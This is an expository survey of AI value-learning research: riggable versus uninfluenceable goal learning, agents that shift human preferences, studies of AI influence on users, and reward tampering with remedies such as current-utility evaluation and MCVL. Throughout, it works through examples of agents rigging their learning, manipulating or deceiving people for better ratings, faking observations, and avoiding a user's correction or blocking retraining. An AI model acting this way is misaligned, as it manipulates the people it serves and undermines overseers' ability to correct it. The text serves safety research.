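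Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), suggested that an unriggable process is like a treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, even though it affects every patient.

In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can invert this goal so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it does, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent inverts its goal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

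*Uninfluenceable agents* describes a less obvious trick, in which an agent randomises its own goal because waiting for a person to decide is slow. Suppose the household robot serves whatever wish is written on a kitchen slate at noon, and waiting for the resident to write one reduces its reward by 0.05. If it waits, it expects 0.70. If it tosses a coin and writes the result itself, it expects 0.75, although the result is worth only 0.375 by the resident's actual wishes. The robot has not rigged anything, because the coin is equally likely to select either pastime.

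Armstrong's stronger condition from 2015 would have ruled out these tricks. If the coin lands heads, inverting the chess goal changes the probability that white should win from 1 to 0. If the resident wants to garden, the robot's own coin toss changes the expected weight on gardening from 1 to 0.5.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* notes that processes of this intermediate kind are also fragile. The child with independent parents cannot rig the result only because both parents are equally likely to say "banker". If the child finds a diary that raises the mother's probability of saying "banker" to 0.9, the child can make banking more likely by asking her. When the parents agree, a diary changes the probability of hearing "banker" equally for both.

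### When the converse holds

An unriggable process is equivalent to an uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. Armstrong and colleagues proved that for any unriggable process, one can construct a new set of environments and an uninfluenceable process on them. The new environments give the same probabilities for observations, and the new process gives the same expected utility function after every complete history, so an agent behaves the same way with either process.

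*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses a ghost to explain the equivalence. The ghost has already chosen the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. A child who asks only one parent hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, but now a single fact, the ghost's choice, determines the answer.

This equivalence offers limited reassurance. The chess agent that inverts its goal has an uninfluenceable counterpart, which by the theorem also plays to lose. The construction achieves this by including environments in which how the coin lands depends on whether the agent inverted its goal. It may also need utility functions that nobody proposed. In one version for the independent parents, if both would say "banker", the right function is 1.5 times the banking function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, which penalises success as a doctor.

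So a proof that a learning process is uninfluenceable means little unless the designers find its environments believable. Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, raised a related concern in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning*. If people can plainly influence something in the real world, an agent whose starting beliefs rule out that influence may make very odd assumptions about its surroundings, with unsafe or wasteful results.

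### Choosing what is worse by every standard

An agent with a riggable learning process may steer its learning in a way that is worse according to every goal it could end up with. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The banking function gives every history a value of 10 and the doctor function gives every history a value of 1, except that both subtract 1 if the child asks the mother. The child asks the mother, because it would then learn the banking function and get 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father would teach it the doctor function and get it 1. But both functions rate asking the father more highly, the banking function by 10 to 9 and the doctor function by 1 to 0.

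The household robot can make the same mistake. Suppose persuading the resident lowers utility by 0.1, whichever utility function is right. The robot expects 0.8 from persuading her and turning on the television, and 0.75 from asking her, so it persuades her. Turning on the television without saying anything would have been better by 0.1 under both of its candidate functions, and the robot accepts this loss only because persuasion changes which function it ends up with.

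Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy when another is certain to be better under every candidate function. Suppose policy A is certain to beat policy B under every candidate. Each candidate can then be given a pass mark above B's best result and below A's worst. For any mixture of candidates, combining their pass marks in the same proportions gives a mark that A exceeds and B misses. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same mixture on average, and so to the same average pass mark. A therefore has a higher expected value than B, and the agent will not choose B.

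Conversely, they proved that for any riggable process, one can replace the candidate utility functions, without changing how the agent learns, so that the best policy sacrifices value with certainty. If a riggable process seems to work well, that therefore depends on the particular goals its designers gave it.

Small changes to an agent's abilities can make a learning process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns a reward for admitting people to a private forum if they know the password. At first the bot only checks what people type. Its designers then let it approach people and ask for the password. If it can write any message, it has an incentive to include the password in its request.

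An agent may also stop learning just before the evidence would commit it to a goal. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI must find out from two guards whether people prefer cake or death. One guard always lies, and the AI will accept the other's answer once it is 99 per cent sure which guard is honest. It is 98 per cent sure, expects the honest guard to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It therefore has a reason to stop investigating, or to force the honest guard to change his answer before investigating further.

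### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues showed how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual, meaning a statement about what would have happened in different circumstances. They compared three instructions about a goal written on paper in an envelope:

- If the agent must pursue the goal that someone wrote there an hour ago, it can only discover what the paper says.
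- If it must pursue the goal that will be there in an hour, it can write its own.
- If it must pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, it can still write its own message, but doing so reveals nothing about what the paper would have said.

The general method begins with a default policy, π₀, and defines

P₀(u | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(u | h)

For each possible environment, the agent works out what the old learning process would have concluded if the agent had followed the default policy. It treats that conclusion as correct, whatever it actually does. The conclusion depends only on the environment, so the new learning process is uninfluenceable.

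Suppose the household robot's resident always announces at noon how she would like to spend the afternoon. The designers tell the robot to serve the wish she would have announced if the robot had done nothing all morning. Asking at breakfast still scores 0.75 if she names the same wish she would have announced at noon. If the robot persuades her to say "television" at noon, her answer is no evidence of what she would otherwise have said, so persuasion scores only 0.45.

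The repair works even if persuasion really changes what she wants, whereas a robot instructed to serve her evening wishes fails in that case. The repair also handles other people's influence sensibly. If a friend visits and interests her in a television series, the new wish counts, because the friend would have visited without the robot too. Hibbard's δ would have attributed the new wish to the robot.

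Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on the career example, using a grid of 12 squares. Money lies one square north of the agent and is worth 10 to a banker. A stethoscope lies one square south and is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each career a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default is to go to the mother, so it treats her answer as right, and the researchers scored both agents by that answer. They trained each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method.

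| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent's own estimate | Ordinary agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say "banker", the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, while the ordinary agent first walks over to ask her and then walks back for the money. The ordinary agent already knows her answer, but its learning rule gives banking full weight only after it has asked.

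If both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent does not ask them. Asking would commit it to the stethoscope, so it stays undecided and takes the money, which it values at 5, half its full value of 10. The household robot would avoid asking for the same reason if a broken spade reduced the value of gardening to 0.4. It would know that the resident would say "gardening", so it would expect 0.4 from asking and 0.45 from turning on the television without asking.

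When the parents' answers are independent, the ordinary agent asks the father because he is nearer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever he disagrees with the mother. Its score is low because the researchers chose to treat the mother as right. The counterfactual agent would have earned only 2.25 if they had scored it by the father's answers. The experiment shows that the repair makes an agent follow the evidence its designers chose, but it doesn't test whether they chose well.

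Another repair, purely algebraic, adds a correction to the learned function after each action so that its average always matches the average under the default policy. If the household robot's default is to ask, the correction after persuasion leaves it with an even mixture of gardening and television, as it should. But an unriggable process can still reach conclusions that are not sensible. If the robot's default is to persuade, the correction produces a function that penalises gardening whenever the robot asks her and she says "television".

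### What the robot would have to know

The robot needs to predict what would have happened if it had acted differently that morning. Each day, it either questions the resident or stays silent, so it never observes both what she says after a question and what she would have said without one. After many days, it may know that she names television half the time in each case. These frequencies are consistent with her answer at breakfast always matching the wish she would have announced at noon, but also with the two being unrelated.

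Asking is worth 0.75 to the robot if the answers always match. If they match with probability q, asking is worth more than turning on the television unasked only when q is above 0.6. The robot could not learn q from more days of the same kind. The child faces this problem too, because if the father says "doctor", the mother's answer is still unknown if the parents are independent but certain in the world of the ghost. Designers could reasonably assume that a plain question seldom changes what someone wants, but the robot would then be relying on that assumption.

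The choice of default also causes problems. If the default is that nobody ever switched the robot on, after five years it must imagine how the resident would have lived without it. She might have moved in with her daughter and given up the garden. If the default restarts each morning, the robot can persuade her today and benefit tomorrow, when she really would announce television unprompted. The process is then uninfluenceable within each day but riggable from one day to the next.

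Counterfactual learning also disregards changes of mind that result from good advice. For example, the robot may be the only one who has heard that it will rain. Without its help, the resident would have announced "gardening" at noon, so the robot must keep serving that wish even after she hears the forecast and sensibly changes her mind.

### Which fact settles the matter

An uninfluenceable process needs some fact about the world that determines the right utility function, but the definition allows any fact. Armstrong acknowledged this in *Learning and manipulating learning*. If an AI asks one of the two guards and accepts the answer without knowing whether he is the liar, it learns what a guard would say instead of what people prefer. This is still learning in the formal sense, because the answer rules out some possible worlds.

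No observation reveals a preference by itself. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* argues that an AI needs "bridging assumptions" to infer preferences from behaviour, for example to infer what someone likes from their order of Sichuan hot pot in a restaurant. Armstrong and colleagues added that even "ask a parent" requires definitions of asking and of a parent, but they set that problem aside.

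The required fact may also not exist yet. In the discussion below *Uninfluenceable agents*, one commenter described a pessimistic view in which people construct their deepest values by reflecting over time, so an agent cannot discover them at the start. Another replied that the values must already be implicit in how a person's brain works, since otherwise the person would have no reason to care where the reflection led. The first commenter distinguished "narrow" values, such as having a nice time now, from "ambitious" ones about how the universe should go in the long run. This distinction seems useful because there is plausibly already a fact this morning about whether the resident wants to garden today, but what she would want for the next thousand years may depend on who helps her think about it.

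Even with the right fact, the definitions protect only the choice of utility function. Holtman showed this with a case like Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. An agent that is certain from the start that it should maximise its teacher's smiles has an uninfluenceable learning process, but it still has a reason to drug the teacher. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) also considers an assistant and a person who share a fixed utility function that only the person knows. It shows that if the person tends to choose better options but sometimes errs, the assistant can have an incentive to interfere with what the person sees.

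Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must settle most of these questions before they switch the agent on. Armstrong and colleagues warned that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can affect what those people do. They suggested looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and correct. The household robot's process could be slightly riggable without making persuasion worthwhile, since persuasion beats asking only if it raises the weight on television above 5/6. That margin depends on how much better television scores than gardening. If the robot could score only 0.1 by gardening, asking would be worth 0.5, and persuasion would beat it once the weight rose above 0.56.

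## Agents whose actions change what people want

An uninfluenceable learning process needs a fact to learn about. But in the morning a resident may want to garden, and by evening, after the robot has persuaded her, sincerely prefer television. The robot may know both facts perfectly and still not know which wish to serve.

Designers could have the agent use the values people held before it influenced them. But people also change their minds for good reasons, which is why Hibbard wanted AI systems to update their values as humanity changes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues similarly that holding individuals to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often develop.

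### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, to cover such cases. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and one reward function, R(s, a, s′). Their dynamic-reward version, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of "cognitive states". A cognitive state θ includes anything about a person that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition rule covers the person as well as the world:

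T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability that action aₜ leads to the next state sₜ₊₁ and the next cognitive state θₜ₊₁. Any θ can be used to evaluate any step, even one at which the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, the resident's evening can be evaluated by her preferences in the morning, and vice versa.

A policy is optimal for a cognitive state θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over the whole period. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. In their main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob rates each step without conspiracy theories at 10 and each step with them at −100. The converted Bob rates each step without them at −100 and each step with them at 100,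 so no policy is optimal for both.

### Choosing whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts. Besides Bob, they considered Derek, an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek most wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue this ambition, but he would then hate being a poet.

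| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob | What the AI does to Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
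| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI must not change how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | The person at the present step, ignoring the future | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

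In the household robot example, persuading the resident scores 0.45 by her initial preferences and 0.9 by her final ones, while asking her scores 0.75 by either. The robot therefore asks her under the initial objective and persuades her under the final one. It also persuades her under the real-time objective, because she already wants television by the time she watches it.

The real-time objective can look harmless over short periods. Converting Bob gives a reward of -100 at the first step and 100 at each later step. Over two steps that totals 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, but over three steps it totals 100, compared with 30. Or suppose the robot knows that the resident wants gardening, which gives a reward of 0.6 a day, and would need a whole day to change her mind. Television would then give 0.9 a day, so persuasion yields more total reward if the robot plans at least four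 days ahead. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version for cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. If the changed person's long-run average reward is higher than any the unchanged person could get, making the change yields more total reward over a long enough horizon.

Making the agent short-sighted does not reliably solve the problem. A news service that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets a high rating now, and will miss the later loss of the reader's trust that a longer planning horizon would include.

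Judging by initial preferences has two weaknesses. First, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because he will ask for more of the same. Second, the initial objective can still give the AI a reason to change someone. Derek originally wanted to be a poet, so the AI makes him one and then ignores his unhappiness.

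The natural-shifts objective avoids the first weakness by following the changes that would have happened anyway, much like the counterfactual method for making a learning process uninfluenceable. But an agent with this objective still makes Derek a poet, and it gets no credit for helping someone develop further than they would have without it.

### When caution prevents any help

The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harmful influence in both examples, but both have serious drawbacks. The constrained objective requires the AI to let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI, so in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the AI does nothing.

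ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") allows an agent to influence what a person wants if every reachable version of the person considers the agent's policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass this test, it chooses one such that no switch to another passing policy would be better for one version without being worse for another.

Whether the household robot may persuade the resident then depends on what would happen without it. Suppose she wants to garden, and an afternoon without the robot is worth 0 whether judged by a wish for gardening or a wish for television. Persuading her to want television and turning it on is worth 0 by the gardening wish, which is no worse than inaction, and 0.9 by the television wish. The rule therefore permits both this and gardening, and gives no basis for choosing between them.

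Now suppose she would have spent the afternoon on something worth 0.4 by either wish. Persuasion fails because it is worth 0 to her gardening self, gardening fails because it is worth 0 to her television self, and no mixture of gardening and television passes. The robot must do nothing, although she wants gardening and it could provide an afternoon worth 0.6. Her television self rules out gardening even though that self will never exist unless the robot creates it.

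Carroll and colleagues accepted that ParetoUD may be too restrictive, and suggested that if no action satisfies it, designers should consider whether to build the system at all. That is sensible for a system whose main effect is to change people, but seems excessive for a robot that could just dig the flower beds.

### The same numbers for education and addiction

No single choice of date for judging what a person wants can be right in every case, because changes that people would welcome and changes they would condemn can have identical ratings and transitions. Carroll and colleagues showed this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, with exercise in place of conspiracy theories. Any rule that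 uses only the states, ratings and transitions must therefore treat the two cases alike, so an agent that follows it will either draw Bob into conspiracy theories or fail to nudge Diana to exercise.

The household robot could face the same difficulty. Suppose the resident wants to garden, which she rates at 0.6. In one version, the robot teaches her enough about opera that she would rather watch a broadcast. In another, it gets her hooked on a shopping channel. In both, she rates watching television at 0 in the morning and 0.9 in the evening. Judging by her morning ratings rules out both the education and the addiction, while judging by her evening ratings allows both. Hibbard's δ test also treats the two cases alike, because in both she later rates the same events more highly than she did before.

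These examples arguably leave out relevant facts. If the model recorded whether the robot taught her or exploited a weakness, a rule could treat the two houses differently. Carroll and colleagues agreed that the result depends partly on an incomplete model, but doubted that designers could include everything relevant in practice. Their argument shows that distinguishing legitimate influence from manipulation requires information about how the change happened, not that the two are indistinguishable.

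### Judging how the change happened

Nora Ammann argues in *Premise one* (2023) that human values are malleable. Her workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by the process of change, not by whether the new values are good. Her main criterion is self-determination, which includes whether the person can slow, stop or redirect the change as it happens.

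Whether a change in preferences seems legitimate can depend on how it happens. For example, three people might each come to love jazz. The first suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for weeks until he enjoys them. The second joins a cult that instils a love of jazz with drugs and psychological pressure. The third watches jazz videos because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them. The first change seems legitimate and the second does not, although the result is the same. The third is less clear, because the viewer never set out to like jazz and the platform's commercial incentives shaped what he saw.

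This criterion would separate the two robots if the resident had asked to learn about opera and could stop the lessons whenever she liked. But an agent that can change her wishes may also change her wish to stop. If designers told it to preserve her freedom to turn off the shopping channel, it could leave her the remote control and make her so fond of the channel that she never turns it off. She would formally keep the option, but the agent would have corrupted her preference about being changed rather than her preference for television. Designers could avoid this by requiring that she have a real ability to resist, though they would then have to define and measure that ability.

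Self-determination may also be too strict a requirement for education, since small children do not choose to learn to read. It can also rule out a good change that someone has to finish once they start, like crossing a bridge where stopping would be dangerous.

An agent could also consult people's preferences about changes in their own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to such preferences and distinguished permissible change from manipulation. The robot could ask the resident whether she would like to develop an interest in opera. Her answer would at least be evidence from before the robot began to influence her. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions do not score changes from one reward function to another.

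### Selves who disagree across time

The philosopher L. A. Paul explored a limit of advance consent in her work on transformative experience. Some experiences, such as having a child, may change what people value in ways they cannot fully imagine beforehand, so they cannot be sure in advance how much they will value the experience. This gives the robot less reason to defer to the resident's morning rating of opera, since she may not know what she is rejecting.

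But even if the resident can't imagine enjoying the channel, she can still learn from other people's lives that compulsive shopping often ends in debt. Her morning self may therefore have good reason to refuse the change. An agent that took Paul's point as permission to ignore that refusal could excuse almost any sufficiently drastic alteration in the same way.

A person's later approval is no better as a general test. Pettigrew reports that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about using it to judge nudges. If a nudge changed the person's values, her approval may be one of its effects.

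In *Choosing for changing selves I*, Pettigrew describes deciding whether to adopt a child, which his current values might oppose and his future values as a parent might support. His own solution is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and to assign each outcome a weighted average of the selves' utilities.

Let w be the weight on the resident's later self. The robot would value persuasion at

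0.45(1 − w) + 0.9w

Asking is worth 0.75 to both selves, because she keeps the wish she started with. With equal weights, persuasion is worth 0.675, so the robot asks. It persuades her only if w, the weight on her persuaded self, exceeds 2/3. But if the change lasts and each day's self has an equal weight, three persuaded selves and one original self make w equal to 3/4, so the robot persuades her.

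This compromise treats the dates more fairly than choosing one of them, but it again rewards an agent for making people easier to please. Averaging also requires a common scale, so that 0.9 from the evening self means more satisfaction than 0.6 from the morning self. Carroll and colleagues noted that philosophers dispute such comparisons and that selves could exaggerate. If the original Bob lowered his rating of conspiracy theories to prevent his conversion, the converted Bob could raise his in response, and the exchange could continue without end. Pettigrew's method may help a person decide about her own future, but it does not specify when a robot may make that decision for her. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he observed that philosophers had hardly considered what preference change means for autonomy.

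### Limiting the amount of influence

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a more measurable safeguard, which limits how far and how fast an AI system may shift someone's preferences. One limit applies to each step and another to the total over a period. The baseline may vary, so a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. Suggested measures of the distance between preferences include the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Wasserstein distance.

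The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Suppose the robot moves the resident's probability of choosing television from 0.5 to 1. In one jump, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.31 bits. If the robot makes the same change in ten equal steps and designers add up the divergences between successive steps, the total is only about 0.05 bits. A robot that worked gradually could therefore make the full change while using about a sixth of the allowance. Designers could prevent this by comparing her current probability with a fixed baseline, or by adding up absolute changes in probability, which total 0.5 either way.

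Limits of this kind could reduce the damage from influence that no one has classified correctly, but they do not distinguish harmful influence from beneficial influence. A good opera course might change someone faster than a slow addiction does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much AI influence is benign or beneficial, and that trying to minimise manipulation could make systems less useful.

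### Evidence of influence on preferences

These formal examples assume that AI systems can change what people want. Three experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) provide some evidence that they can. In two of them, people recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Both the AI and the human listeners were told to be supportive.

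The final analysis included 944 people. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1 per cent chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human.

In the third experiment, 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Before and after the 28 days, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human to discuss personal matters with.

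| Conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Random assignment makes it likely that the type of conversation caused much of the difference between groups, but it is harder to determine what kind of change it caused. After a single conversation, people rated AI as more supportive than they had expected, so some may have wanted good support as before and learned a new way to get it. Others may have come to want human company less. Either change would produce the same percentages. Shi and colleagues measured what people said they would choose, not whom they later turned to.

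The AI in these conversations did not need a goal of changing anyone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence covers such side effects because it compares a person's development with what would have happened without the system. Other work examines systems with an incentive or an instruction to influence people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to get good ratings through manipulation or deception. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Because the users were simulated, the results are better evidence of what the training rewards than of how real people would respond. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*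 (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions. The agents had no instructions on which tactics to use.

Deliberately influencing people can sometimes help an agent learn. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether rewording questions would make people's answers fit the model of choice that a learning algorithm assumes. A wording that encouraged people to compare changes in expected reward led to near-optimal performance more often. A wording based on regret helped with larger sets of answers but not consistently with smaller ones. A ban on influencing people's answers would rule out both improvements, although neither requires changing what people want from their lives.

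Preferences may also shift without deliberate influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that people's moral preferences were unstable over time, and that this made an AI's performance much worse for some groups than for others. The paper suggests that a change deserves more weight if it reflects careful thought about all the information. A single answer from each date would not show whether such thought was the reason for the change.

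*Who's in Charge?* (2026) applies the distinction to real conversations with language models, giving criteria for separating distorted values from legitimate development. Signs of distortion include a user saying that the AI talked them into a moral position, or later rejecting a view they had adopted wholesale from it. The criteria require explicit evidence that the AI caused the change, so a user who credits a therapist does not count. This reduces false accusations, but it misses people who never notice the influence or who come to approve of it, as the resident would if the household robot succeeded completely in making her love the shopping channel.

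## Judging each update by the current utility function

A robot that persuades a resident to prefer television gains from doing so only if it then scores the evening by her new preference. Current-utility evaluation is meant to remove that gain. This rule made the realistic agent refuse to change its goal to "always score 1", but it would also make that agent disable updates its designers wanted. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) worked out which incentives remain under several versions of the rule. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained an agent that applies the rule to its own experience.

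### Tracing an incentive through a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows show what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

A small diagram of the household robot needs two squares, for what it does in the morning and in the afternoon. One circle stands for the utility function stored in the robot at noon, another for the afternoon the resident actually has, and a diamond for the robot's score. Three routes lead from the morning action to the score:

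- The service route: morning action → resident's afternoon → score.
- The scoring route: morning action → stored function → score.
- The control route: morning action → stored function → afternoon action → resident's afternoon → score.

Designers want the robot to use only the service route. On the scoring route, the robot changes the standard it uses to evaluate the afternoon. On the control route, it changes or protects its stored utility function because that function will determine its later actions.

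An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of the agent's decisions to its score. A causal diagram without such a path rules out the incentive, but a path doesn't prove the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguished two kinds of reward tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the program that computes its reward, or the feedback that trains that program. It tampers with the inputs if it feeds the program false information without changing the program itself, like a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. If the resident's answers train the reward function, persuading her is tampering with that function.

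They illustrated the first kind with a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function at first rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both to +1 and collects everything.

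Current-reward-function optimisation applies current-utility evaluation to a reward function. The agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function, so it has no incentive to change that function just to get higher scores. Whether it has an incentive to control the function in order to influence its own future behaviour depends on how it predicts that behaviour.

An agent that takes later changes to its utility function into account is the same as the realistic agent described earlier. It can still influence those changes, so it has a reason to preserve its present function. In the grid example, it avoids the user and the tiles and keeps gathering rocks.

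Like the ignorant agent, an agent that ignores later changes to its utility function plans as if those changes would not affect its behaviour. This also removes the control route, so the agent has no reason to avoid the user or step on the tiles. It passes the user, who corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. But this works only because the user is on its path. The agent sees no benefit in correction, so it would not make a detour to be corrected.

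These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning nothing else in the world responds to it directly. Otherwise, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. The function must also score only the state of the world, not future reward functions. The results for the agent that considers later changes also assume that reward functions carry no information about how the world will develop. If they did, the agent might alter one just to learn from the user's reaction.

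Everitt and colleagues thought the choice between the two agents should depend on whether designers care more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about being able to change it. The training method may partly determine which agent they get. Earlier work suggests that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, produce agents that consider later changes to the reward function. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available next, may produce agents that ignore them.

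Neither agent fully meets the resident's needs. If the robot's current utility function averages over her two possible wishes, gardening scores 0.30 and television scores 0.45. The table compares the possible ways of scoring the afternoon.

| How the robot scores the afternoon | Asks and follows her answer | Persuades her and turns on the television | Turns on the television without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
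| By the function it will have afterwards | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| By its present average, considering later changes | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| By its present average, ignoring later changes | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| By its present method of learning what she wanted that morning | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The second row shows the realistic robot, which would rather disable its updates than follow her answer. In the third, the robot expects to turn on the television whatever she says, so it has no preference between asking and persuading, and even a slight penalty for asking would stop it from doing so. The robot has a reason to ask and no reason to persuade only in the last row. There it plans as Dewey's value learner does, and Everitt and colleagues likewise recommended that an agent that learns its reward function maximise the predicted output of its current learning process.

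If that process is uninfluenceable, the robot can affect what it knows about her wishes but not the wishes it is trying to serve. Its remaining incentive is to get more information, which is usually welcome, but it might interrogate her forcefully to do so. The robot also relies on its designers' assumptions about how her answers relate to her wishes, and if those are wrong, it may ignore a genuine correction. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggested making the agent ignore later changes to the learning process, so that it has no reason to stop its users from replacing a faulty process.

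### Tampering with the inputs

None of this stops an agent from feeding false observations to a reward function it has left intact. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only the four squares nearest to it in one direction. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compared to taping pictures to a camera lens. A reward function that counts visible diamonds then gives the maximum reward even when the goal area is empty.

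One remedy is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, including the agent's visits to the place where it picks up the fake pictures. In the grid, a function could reward the agent only if it steps up, then right, then stops. Such a function exists whenever some fixed sequence of actions reliably does the task. But a designer who knew the right actions could program them directly, so this proof that a solution exists gives little help in finding one.

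Hibbard's model-based utility is more practical. The reward function scores the agent's beliefs, and an agent that remembers taping a picture to the lens doesn't believe the diamond is there. The agent can therefore no longer gain reward by faking observations, but it could by altering its model. Retraining the model can also cause problems. Suppose the model represents 90 per cent confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. This gives the agent a reason to prevent retraining, but only if it considers later changes.

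The method assumes that the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly and that observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. It also does not help when the reward function describes the wrong task.

### An agent that screens its own experience

Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) is a training method that takes this idea from arguments about ideal agents and applies it to ordinary neural networks. The agent treats each new experience as a proposed change to itself, and learns from it only if the resulting behaviour looks no worse by its current estimate of value.

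The agent learns two things for this estimate. A reward model predicts the reward for each action in each situation, and a value function predicts the total discounted reward from then on. Together they score n steps of behaviour:

score = Σₜ γᵗ · (predicted reward at step t) + γⁿ · (predicted value from step n)

The sum runs over t from 0 to n − 1. An experience consists of a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. The agent handles each one as follows:

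1. It compares the reward with its reward model's prediction. If the two are close, it accepts the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps on its stored experience. One copy also trains on the new experience.
3. It tries out both copies from the same starting situations and scores them with its present estimate, which stays frozen during the comparison.
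4. If the copy that used the new experience scores at least as well, the agent stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the task.
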